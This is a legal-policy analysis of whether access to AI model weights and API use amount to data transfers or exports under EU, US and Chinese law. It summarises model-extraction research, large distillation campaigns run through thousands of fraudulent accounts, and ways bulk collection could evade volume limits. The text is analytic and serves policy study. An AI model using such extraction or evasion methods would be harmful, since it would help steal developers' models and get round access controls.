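Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it.

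An agency cannot remove a regulation with a press release, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that BIS still planned to publish a formal notice "shortly". Some accounts nevertheless treat the announcement as the end of the rule. Akin Gump's briefing, which reports Kessler's instruction, is titled *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

The notice took 18 months. BIS sent a rule rescinding parts of the framework to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The official text of the regulations still contained the provision on foreign-made weights in April, so Category 4E091 was still formally in force, though unenforced, when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June.

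BIS finally rescinded the framework in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign use of AI chips, which said that the AI Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed 4E091 and took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Sources that date the removal to 2025 mistakenly give the year it was announced. Senator Elizabeth Warren's request to the GAO may add to the confusion, because she asked whether the press release itself counted as a rule on 19 November 2025, exactly a year before the rescission took effect.

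The United States now has no export-control category specifically for model weights. Unpublished weights in the country are still subject to the export regulations, and BIS can impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter. 4E091 was never tested, so it provides no evidence about how BIS would have handled foreign administrators, outside testers or anyone else with remote access to weights.

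### "Making available" in EU export law

The EU has its own export controls for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Regulation 2021/821 defines an export of software or technology as sending it electronically to a destination outside the EU's customs territory. The definition also covers reading technology out over the telephone and "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to people or companies outside that territory. The exporter is whoever decides to send it or make it available.

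This definition is much closer to the EDPB's definition of a transfer than to the American definition of a release. If a company in Munich gives a customer in Chile access to a folder of controlled designs, the natural reading is that it has exported them even if the customer never opens the folder. Nationality generally matters less than in the United States. Letting a Chilean engineer read the designs in Munich is not an export, although separate rules on technical assistance can apply to visitors from abroad when the work relates to weapons.

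The definition determines only what counts as an export. An export needs a licence if the item is on the EU's control list or if the regulation's rules on dangerous end uses apply. For weights that meet one of those conditions, giving a person outside the EU a login that allows copying would very probably be an export. It is less clear whether API access would be, because the customer receives answers and no software, but letting someone run software arguably makes it available to them.

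### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 14 technologies to the country's list of prohibited exports and 26 to its list of restricted ones, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of those 40, 23 concern AI.

Chan (2026) reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that China would prohibit the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict models with at least two trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities. The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters.

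Like the AI Diffusion Rule, China's draft distinguishes a model from its use. It covers deploying restricted models overseas but excludes access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said websites and mobile apps would also be exempt (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). China's data rules are much stricter, treating data as having left the country as soon as someone abroad can query it.

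China and the United States differ over published weights. BIS exempted them from 4E091, while the same state-affiliated account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. This suggests that China thinks the government should supervise open releases. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported the same day that exporters of specified technologies had to register in advance while the final catalogue was pending. Some companies were therefore registering their exports while the plan was still a draft.

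## Applying the remote-access rule to model weights

A legislature could copy the EDPB's test for a transfer and replace "personal data" with "the weights of a frontier model". A developer would then make a transfer whenever it sent its weights to a separate organisation abroad or made them available to one. The table applies this rule to six arrangements and compares it with US export law.

In each arrangement, an Irish developer trained its model in the United States, so American export rules apply to the weights wherever they go. The United States no longer has a control category for weights, so we also assume that the US Commerce Department has sent a letter requiring a licence for them.

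| Arrangement | Transfer under the borrowed rule? | Could the developer lose control of the weights? | Export or release under US rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee lives and works abroad | No | Yes, if her account permits copying | Not from the login alone; copying the weights abroad is a reexport |
| A foreign subsidiary has administrator rights | Yes, once it has the account | Yes | The same as for the employee |
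| A foreign host stores encrypted weights without the key | Yes | Very unlikely | No, if the storage meets the encryption conditions |
| The same host runs the model | Yes | Yes, unless special hardware keeps the host out | Yes |
| An outside evaluator abroad has white-box access | Unclear, unless the evaluator can download the weights | Depends on the interface | Perhaps, if the evaluator learns controlled technology |
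| An engineer takes a laptop on a business trip | No | Yes, if it holds the weights or a login that permits copying | Yes, if it holds readable weights |

### Employees and subsidiaries

An engineer moves from Dublin to Bangalore, keeps her job, and logs in to the developer's servers every day with an account that can read the weight files. George, the Polish employee in the EDPB's example, was only on a business trip, but the same reasoning fits her because she remains part of the company however long she stays in India. The borrowed rule therefore doesn't cover her access, even though she could copy the weights or the local police could order her to.

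If the developer moves an employee's contract to an Indian subsidiary and changes nothing else, giving her an account that can open the weight files becomes a transfer, because companies in the same group can count as separate parties. Giving her the same access would probably not be a transfer if the developer employed her through an Indian branch instead.

The distinction has some basis, because a subsidiary has local directors whom the Indian government can instruct, and it may have a whole team with administrator rights. The borrowed rule therefore gives a sensible answer for the subsidiary but a poor one for the engineer, because the government can pressure her whoever pays her salary.

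Corporate structure matters much less under US law. An unused login is not a release to either the engineer or the subsidiary, and copying the weights to India is a reexport no matter who does it. The answer is less certain when somebody works on the weights without copying them. Harvard Law Review suggests in a footnote that access to weights is probably a release of technology, because weights and architecture together make up the entire working model. However, the definition of a release depends on what an inspection reveals, not on how much the item can do. The suggestion is more convincing if the weights themselves count as technology, which is how BIS classified them in the AI Diffusion Rule, because displaying them would then reveal some technology even to a viewer who understood none of it.

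Under the borrowed rule, there is no transfer when the engineer goes on a business trip, just as there was none when the employee emigrated. This holds even if the laptop contains the whole model, and a model with a trillion parameters can fit on a single large drive. However, the EDPB says a transfer takes place if a travelling employee makes data available to a public authority abroad. An engineer who unlocks the laptop for a border officer there would therefore cause a transfer, but by then the officer may have a copy. US rules apply sooner, because carrying readable weights across a border is an export or reexport.

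### The foreign host

Suppose the developer now rents space in a foreign data centre for a backup. It encrypts the weights in Ireland and keeps the keys there. As with an encrypted backup of personal data, the borrowed rule counts this as a transfer, but US rules do not count it as an export if it meets their encryption conditions. The US approach reflects the risk better, because the host cannot use the encrypted file.

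A month later, the developer asks the host to run the model for nearby customers. The host's computers must ordinarily decrypt the weights to run it, so anyone with enough control over those machines may be able to take a readable copy. The danger is now far greater, but the result under the borrowed rule is the same. Only the safeguards would differ, since encryption protects the backup but not a model in use. The result under US rules changes because the developer has now supplied weights that the host's machines can read.

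### The outside evaluator

The evaluator is harder to classify. Suppose an Australian nonprofit studies the model's activations and gradients through an interface on the developer's servers. Letting the nonprofit download the weights would clearly be a transfer, because it is a separate organisation abroad. But the interface shows only numbers computed from the weights. The rule would have to specify whether making those numbers available counts as making the weights available.

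This problem is less common with personal data, because showing part of a record discloses that part. Activations are not part of the weights, but Charnock and colleagues warn that they can help someone reconstruct a model. A rule that counts access to activations as a transfer will cover even interfaces designed well enough that nobody could realistically extract the model through them, while a rule that doesn't will miss interfaces that make extraction possible.

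US release law may fit this case better than the others. A skilled researcher could learn a good deal from the model's activations and gradients about how to build one like it, and that kind of learning counts as a release of technology under that law. But a licence requirement for the weights alone might not cover what the researcher learned.

The evaluator could also send staff to Dublin to work in a secure room from which nobody can remove a file. The EDPB requires the importer to be geographically in a third country, but here the organisation is in Australia and its staff are in Ireland. None of the EDPB's twelve examples covers such a visit. Under US rules, the answer would still depend on the visitors' nationality and what they learned, so the secure room might not change it, though the room would greatly reduce the risk of theft.

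### Viewing weights and copying them

The remote-access rule suits model weights less well than personal data, mainly because weights are useful only to somebody who can copy them or run the model. A patient's diagnosis, by contrast, is disclosed to anyone who reads it.

Some rough arithmetic shows the size of the difference. Assume a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, so the file is 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or one terabyte. A text window with 50 rows of 200 characters can show 5,000 bytes at a time in hexadecimal, the notation programmers use, which needs two characters per byte. If the window changes twice a second, it shows 10 kilobytes a second:

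10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 10<sup>4</sup> bytes per second = 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about 3.2 years

Someone recording a screen day and night would need over six years to copy the weights of either Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, which have more than two trillion parameters each. Sending a one-terabyte weight file over a one-gigabit connection would take about two and a quarter hours.

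Seeing only part of the weights also does little harm. A full day of recording the text window would capture less than a thousandth of them, and nobody could run the model with that. Medical records are different, because someone who sees only twenty of them still learns private information about twenty people.

The three-year figure assumes that the weights are shown as text. A full-screen picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, holds about six million bytes. If a program displayed the weights as coloured dots, one picture a second, the whole file would cross the screen in under two days, provided the connection sent every picture exactly. A screen therefore protects weights only if the developer also controls what the user can run and how much data leaves the server.

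Many logins allow users to do more than view files on a screen. An administrator who can open a file can usually copy it with one command, unless the developer has built the kind of copy-resistant interface that RAND recommended. The administrator may not even need a copy, since they may be able to run the model where it is, without the usual filters.

So it can make sense to treat a login as a transfer of weights, because it may let somebody abroad take or run the model. With personal data, the concern is that a login lets somebody look. The EDPB therefore expressly counts access by screen alone, but a law about weights could probably ignore view-only access if someone had checked that the user had no faster way to get the weights out.

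### The employee gap

Most people with access to a frontier model's weights are probably the developer's own researchers and engineers. They have working accounts, know where the files are and may know what the monitoring would miss. That makes them one of the main threats, whether they act for money, out of conviction or under pressure from a government. The remote-access rule, if applied to weights, would cover none of them, wherever they live.

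Not counting an employee's remote access as a transfer does less harm with personal data than with model weights, because the employer remains answerable in Europe for what the employee does with the data. Holding the employer liable works much less well for weights. If an employee steals them, the developer is itself a victim, and fining it won't recover the copy.

A legislature that borrowed only the GDPR's definition of a transfer would also leave out its general duties, such as taking security measures and reporting data breaches, which still apply to George's trip. It would need a separate security duty covering everyone with access to the weights, and that duty would be the only safeguard on employees' access.

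The exclusion could also lead developers to employ a foreign contractor's engineers directly to avoid the rule. This might improve security if the developers then supervised them more closely, but it might change only the engineers' contracts.

US law has nearly the opposite problem. Rozenshtein points out that an export control on weights would cover the developer's employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, but not ordinary API users, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. He warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government, and would make it very difficult for American companies to recruit from abroad. Yet an American employee who planned to sell the weights could work with them in the United States without a licence.

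### Do weights contain personal data?

If weights contain personal data, nobody needs to borrow the rule, because the GDPR may already apply to them. Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, rejected this idea in July 2024. In the HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), it argued roughly as follows:

1. Software cuts the training text into tokens, so a name such as Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".
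2. The model keeps only numbers that describe how such fragments relate to one another. Neither the fragments nor the numbers refer to a particular person.
3. The EU's highest court has recognised things like IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to particular people or their belongings. The weights contain nothing of this kind.
4. Researchers have extracted training data from models, but doing so takes expertise and money, and usually the original training data to check the results against. It may also be illegal. EU law does not count means of identification that are illegal or disproportionately difficult.

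On this view, merely storing a language model is not processing personal data, so a copy in a foreign data centre would not be a transfer. Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar position in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission then asked the EDPB for a common European position. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the EDPB (2024) disagreed with Hamburg. It accepted that models do not usually contain separate records, but said personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it. If someone can obtain such information by means they are reasonably likely to use, the model is not anonymous and the GDPR applies.

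The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that anyone could extract the personal data of any person in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Authorities decide case by case and must consider access by people who were never supposed to get the model. The developer has to document its claim of anonymity. If an authority cannot confirm that the measures to anonymize the model worked, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

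The EDPB added that the result may differ between a public model and one that only employees can use. A closely guarded model could therefore have a better claim to be anonymous, because fewer people can attack it. The developer might weaken that claim by giving a foreign evaluator direct access.

Hamburg gave up its position within a year. *AI hot mess*, by the law professor Pesch, describes a hearing in Cologne in May 2025 about Meta's plan to train its models on users' posts. Two people who were there told Pesch that Hamburg's commissioner dropped the view that language models are not personal data. Five days later, the HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) told users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models. The authority confirmed in its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, that the EDPB's opinion had replaced its earlier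 theses.

In practice, Hamburg still focuses on the system around a model. When it reviewed LLMoin, a language tool for public administration, it found the filters and other measures sufficient because the tool was for internal use by a limited group. That finding gives little indication of how it would treat an administrator who could copy the model without the filters.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's opinion into a procedure. Under the CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a developer first looks for warning signs, such as duplicated or unusual records in the training data. In most cases, the developer then attacks its own model, starting with the easiest methods. Limiting who can use the model may reduce the chance of extraction, but does not by itself make the model anonymous.

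The CNIL also accepts that a system can fall outside the GDPR even when the model inside it is covered. For this to apply, users must be unable to access or recover the model, and tests must show that they are extremely unlikely to extract personal data. An administrator could therefore be handling personal data while a customer using the same model through a well-protected interface was not.

According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), the EDPB's draft Guidelines 02/2026 on anonymisation accept that the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each has to identify people. A host without the key to encrypted weights might therefore hold no personal data, although the EDPB's older recommendations treat encrypted storage abroad as a transfer with a safeguard. A model's status can also change as extraction techniques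 improve.

### Memorisation in research and in court

Later research has made Hamburg's original view harder to defend. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) reviews studies showing that models memorise more when they are larger and when the training data contains duplicates or rare sequences. In one early study, researchers got GPT-2, a 2019 model, to reproduce people's contact details word for word.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that memorisation varied widely between books and models, but that two of Meta's larger Llama models appeared to have memorised most of several books, and some books entirely. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reported recovering two whole books almost word for word from a commercial model, without access to its weights.

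Copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the internet, so a model's memory of the novel is a poor guide to what it remembers about a private person. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It reports many birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in a web dataset widely used for training, and concludes, after tests that asked a Llama model for such details, that the risk of leakage is real. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) explains that staff of Germany's federal data protection commissioner reached a similar conclusion about large language models in general.

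In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) proposes a definition that fits this evidence. Under it, a model contains personal data if it has learned the link between an identifiable person, a property and a value (for example, a name, "date of birth" and the date) well enough for others to recover it. Staufer also warns that models are worse at reconstructing unique details about people who rarely appear in the training data, and may invent those details.

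A plausible birthday in an answer therefore doesn't prove that the model memorised it. Pesch notes that memorised facts are hard to distinguish from invented ones without full access to the training data. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider trying to prove a breach, but much less of an excuse for the developer, which normally has the training data and has to prove that its model is anonymous.

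Courts have considered memorisation mainly in copyright cases. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the UK judgment in *Getty v Stability AI*, which held that a model's weights had never stored a copy of Getty's works. But Getty had not alleged that the model memorised any of them, so the court did not have to decide how memorisation would have affected the outcome.

In July 2026, a Munich court ruled on this question in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, against the AI music company Suno. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court held that a model contains a reproduction of a work if the work is fixed in its parameters in a form that someone can make perceptible by technical means. The court inferred memorisation because the outputs resembled the songs too closely and at too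 great a length to be chance. The judgment is not final, and Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that GEMA's earlier case against OpenAI is still on appeal.

These rulings apply copyright law, so they don't settle whether weights are personal data under the GDPR. But the Munich court's reasoning, like the EDPB's, counts against Hamburg's argument about fragments. If a song can be present in the parameters without existing as a separate file, it is hard to see why somebody's address could not be.

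On this evidence, a developer that trained on largely unfiltered web text would probably struggle to show that its weights are anonymous for someone with full access to them. If the GDPR applies to what the developer does with the weights, giving a foreign subsidiary, host or evaluator such access would already be a transfer, though giving it to the developer's own employees abroad would not.

However, the GDPR would apply because of the people in the training data, not because of what the model can do. A developer could perhaps take its weights outside the GDPR by removing names and duplicates from the data and training with methods that limit memorisation, but the model would remain just as good at finding ways to break into computers. A small, harmless model that had memorised one person's phone number would still be covered. If *Lindqvist* applies, publishing the weights on a website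 hosted in the EU might not be a transfer, even though the developer could never get them back.

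## Applying the remote-access rule to API use

An API customer abroad resembles the foreign support firm in the EDPB's example, because it is a separate organisation with an account on someone else's servers. But a support worker can call up the stored records, while an API customer receives only the model's responses to its prompts. Whether API access is a transfer therefore depends on what the law is meant to keep within the jurisdiction.

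### Weights, outputs and capability

Suppose an engineering firm in Chile pays an Irish developer for API access and asks the model to find a fault in a pump's control software. The prompt goes to the developer's servers in Ireland, which run the model and send back a page of text.

The weights stay in Ireland, where the firm cannot read, copy or alter them. The output, the page of text, goes to Chile. The firm can keep the text after closing the account, pass it on or use it to train another model.

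The model's capability, here its skill at finding faults in software, is harder to classify. The firm can use it only while its account is open. If the developer closes the account, the firm still has a working pump but can't use the model to repair the next one. However, if the firm has saved a great many of the model's answers, it may be able to train its own model to find some of the same faults, and it would then have kept part of the capability.

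*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) asks whether the export is the weights, the act of running the model or the capability itself. Hoefer writes that export rules cover sending a file, but fit awkwardly when a model replies to prompts in real time.

### The argument in five steps

Someone who wanted to treat API access as a transfer could argue as follows:

1. Under the remote-access rule, a developer makes a transfer when it makes something protected available to a separate organisation abroad, even if the file stays where it is.
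2. An API makes the model's capability available, and the capability is the reason for protecting the weights in the first place.
3. A customer who collects enough answers can rebuild the model from them, so the API makes the model itself available in the end.
4. Some answers are controlled technical information in their own right.
5. So giving somebody abroad API access is a transfer.

The remote-access rule and any one of the claims about capability, rebuilding or controlled answers would be enough to make API use a transfer of some kind. But what is transferred would depend on the claim, and so would the appropriate safeguards, since those that make sense for a missile design don't make sense for a chatbot subscription.

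### What an account makes available

The first premise describes the EDPB's rule correctly but doesn't establish what the developer has made available. A German hospital might let a Chilean university query its patient database and receive only totals, such as the number of diabetics over 60, without being able to open any records. On the natural reading of the EDPB's criteria, the hospital has made the totals available but not the records. If a total is small enough to identify a patient, the hospital has transferred that patient's data, but not the database.

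Similarly, an API account makes answers available, and an answer is not a piece of the weights. A rule that simply replaced "personal data" with "the weights of a frontier model" would therefore not cover ordinary API use. To cover it, legislators would have to expressly protect the capability or the outputs.

### Borrowing a capability

The second premise is strong. Governments worry about weights because of what a holder could do with them, and someone who can ask a model how to break into a power company's network does not need the weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* similarly argues that a foreign adversary may need only a public website or API to benefit from a model's abilities.

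Losing the weights is still worse than giving API access, because the developer has almost no control over a stolen copy. An API customer also gets the capability, but the developer can read the prompts, refuse some of them and close the account. Although determined users often get past a model's safeguards, a developer that notices can still respond.

Some of the harm from API use can outlast a customer's account. If a customer uses the model to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software, they still know about the flaw after the developer cuts off their access. This is a good reason to control who may use the model's most dangerous abilities. It is a weaker reason to call the use a transfer, because the customer keeps their knowledge of one flaw but not the model's ability to find flaws.

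A rule based on capability would also be very broad. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, which depends on whether a model adds much to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, from a capability-based approach, which depends only on whether the model has a sensitive ability. Nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so the capability-based approach could cover almost all of them. Hoefer takes seriously the main argument for this approach, that nobody can "un-export" a capability after it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may wait too long. But that argument applies much better to weights than to API access, because a developer can close an account.

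If the rule protected capability, a developer that sold subscriptions in 150 countries would be making transfers to 150 countries. The court in *Lindqvist* refused to read the law so that one web page became a transfer to the whole world. The comparison is imperfect because a developer opens each account separately and can turn customers away, which Lindqvist could not do with her readers. Still, such a rule would create a general licensing system for a service that more than a billion people use. If legislators want that system, they should create it deliberately, not by stretching the word "transfer".

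### Recovering the weights through an API

The third premise can mean that a customer recovers the model's weights or trains a different model to behave similarly. There is much less evidence for the first.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that some of a model's weights could be recovered through ordinary API access. For less than $20, the researchers extracted the final layer of two older OpenAI models. They estimated that extracting the same layer of GPT-3.5-turbo, a larger model, would have cost under $2,000. Nobody had previously extracted precise information of this kind from a deployed language model.

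The attack depended on API features that exposed or adjusted the model's internal scores, the numbers that determine how likely each token is to come next. Carlini and colleagues warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One layer is a small part of a model and has no obvious use by itself. The researchers saw no clear way to extend the method to a second layer and did not expect to copy an entire production model exactly.

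That was more than two years ago, and AI has since become far better at all kinds of research, so a developer shouldn't assume there is still no method just because there was none in 2024. But the campaigns that companies and governments have reported since then all concern imitation.

### Learning from the answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is common and often authorised. Companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers.

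Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies were already breaking its rules by having accounts.

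Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation that September in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

It helps to compare the amount of text with the size of a model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, assumed in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so:

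16 million exchanges × 10,000 to 25,000 tokens = 160 to 400 billion tokens

160 to 400 billion tokens × 4 bytes = 0.64 to 1.6 terabytes

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At one byte each, its weights would fill 2.8 terabytes. All the answers Anthropic counted would take up between a quarter and a little over half as much space.

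Stolen weights are much easier to use than a similarly sized file of answers. A thief can run the model the same day, whereas someone with a terabyte of answers has only training examples and still needs a model to train on them, a great deal of computing power and people who know how to do it. Lambert adds that answers from a particular teacher model sometimes make the student model worse, for reasons researchers find hard to predict.

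However, a much smaller amount of model output can be valuable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek used around four billion tokens from its own R1 model to train a set of smaller ones. That is about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 62.1 per cent, and the smallest scored 33.8 per cent. These models are old, but the results show that imitation works, though some of the original model's ability is lost.

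### How much does distillation explain?

The third premise would be close to true in practice, whatever happened to the weights, if distillation were the main reason Chinese models are good. The three agencies take this view, calling distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". In a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official called it the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. But two people who know the Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

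Some details in the agencies' account are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. They may have meant later versions of V3. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher because K3 came out so soon after it. The agencies may have intelligence that they cannot publish, but these details weaken their public case.

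Lambert generally thinks the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model, while DeepSeek's 150,000 would have a negligible effect. He thinks answers from a stronger model are most useful for getting started in a new field, after which a developer still has a lot of training to do. Much of that training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, so another model's answers matter less than they used to. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, goes a little further and doubts that Chinese companies would suffer much if they lost access to American models' answers. Epoch AI's guess, which lies between the two camps, is that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

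Nobody has directly measured the effect of distillation. CNAS, a Washington think tank that regards the practice as a serious strategic threat, explains why in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). A researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without answers from American models, which would require the company's private data and hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS instead infers the benefit from companies' behaviour, arguing that well-run companies would not spend so much on campaigns that were not worth the money. That inference seems sound, but it supports only the claim that distillation is worth its low cost. Even an advocate of sanctions concedes in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular company.

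Both camps agree that collecting a model's answers does not reproduce the full model. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation but also wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported. The third premise is therefore false as it stands, but a weaker version is true. Enough answers can give a competitor part of the capability, which it keeps permanently, even if its account is closed.

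CNAS points out that after one Chinese company has trained on answers from American models, others can learn from its model. Under European data protection law, this would be an onward transfer, and the importer would have to bind the next recipient by contract. But no such contract could cover answers used to train a model whose weights anyone can download.

Harvard Law Review also raises a legal objection. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, although a patient expert could reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious reverse engineering does not amount to a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should. This argument is persuasive for a customer who merely could distil a model, but less so for one who has already collected 13 million answers. It also doesn't help with customers abroad, since sending them object code would be an export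 anyway.

### Answers that are controlled information

The fourth premise does not depend on copying the model. American export law controls certain technical information according to its content. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover information needed to design, make or operate weapons and other defence articles. Just Security argues that a missile guidance schematic is equally dangerous whether it comes from an engineer, a photocopier or a chat window, and the legal definitions do not mention the author.

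The Law Reform Institute, an American research organisation, worked with an ITAR expert to test this. It asked publicly available models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of defence articles, without trying to trick them. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The institute did not build a way to check the answers, so the tests show that models can produce such information but not how often or how accurately. Models have improved a good deal since then.

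Both sets of US export rules exclude published information, but Just Security gives three reasons why this exclusion does not always cover the output of a model trained mostly on public text. A model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that no single source contained. Some of its training text may not meet the legal definition of published material, which is stricter for weapons than for commercial technology. And an answer to one customer is not a publication, even if anyone could have bought the same subscription. The first reason is the strongest, because much of engineering skill is knowing which public facts belong together.

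If an answer sent to a customer abroad is controlled, someone must be its exporter. Just Security concludes that this is most plausibly the company that runs the model and gave the customer access, since the customer is the recipient. Civil liability under these rules doesn't depend on fault, so a developer might be liable even if the customer had tricked the model into answering. The same reasoning would apply to a developer's foreign employees in the United States, who may use internal models with fewer safeguards than the public versions. For these employees, at least, developers could use the logs, screening and training that universities and defence companies already use to manage foreign colleagues' access to controlled work.

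Compliance looks close to impossible for an API open to the public. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the result also depends on who receives it. The same answer from a model might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. The model cannot reliably identify which of them is typing. Blocking every technical subject that might be controlled would remove much of what engineers and students use the models for.

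Harvard Law Review makes a narrower objection to applying this theory to API access as a whole. The answers a customer might request do not exist yet, so an account gives at most potential access to them, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release. Just Security's argument still holds for answers that a model has actually given, but it also shows that the fourth premise does little to prove that the model itself is exported. Just as an engineer who reads a controlled design over the telephone exports the design but not her education, a developer whose model sends a controlled schematic to Chile exports the schematic but not the model.

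Personal data works the same way. If a model's answer to a foreign company includes someone's home address, the developer may well have transferred that address under the GDPR, but the model's other answers to the company would not become transfers as a result.

### Four kinds of API use

None of the premises shows that API access in general is a transfer of the model, but they do show that some kinds of API access are closer to a transfer than others.

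| Kind of API use | What a customer abroad can keep | What it comes closest to transferring |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Some answers | Only the information in them |
| Bulk collection | Enough answers to train another model | Part of the capability |
| Fine-tuning | Answers from a model altered to suit the customer | The same as ordinary queries or bulk collection, depending on the amount |
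| Access to internal scores | Numbers that can reveal something about the weights | A small part of the weights |

Of the kinds of API use considered here, access to internal scores best fits the legal idea of a transfer, because it is the only one through which outsiders have recovered actual weights. It is probably not the most damaging. The weights Carlini and colleagues recovered were of little use, and the main providers have since restricted the features involved.

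Bulk collection of API outputs leaves the weights on the server, but the developer can permanently lose part of its advantage to a competitor without the same safeguards. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

Fine-tuning through an API can be more dangerous than ordinary use because it makes the model less restricted. But the developer keeps the altered weights, so the customer's access is no more permanent than before. Fine-tuning therefore belongs under rules about misuse, not transfer, unless the developer hands over the altered weights.

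### Could the law draw a line by volume or purpose?

The law might say that a customer who collects more than a set number of tokens, in the millions, has received a transfer. This limit is attractive because a computer can apply it, but it could miss a customer who used many accounts unless somebody knew that the accounts belonged together. The campaigns that Anthropic described averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account (16 million divided by 24,000), which a busy programmer could send in a few weeks.

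A limit on API use is harder to enforce when customers reach a model through cloud companies. CNAS explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts and answers with the model's developer. A customer who spread its questions over several providers could stay under the limit at each.

It is also unclear where to set the limit. Lambert considered 150,000 exchanges negligible, but Reuters describes a 2024 project in which researchers at a Shanghai university selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and used them to further train an Alibaba model. A limit low enough to cover that project would also cover a great many ordinary businesses.

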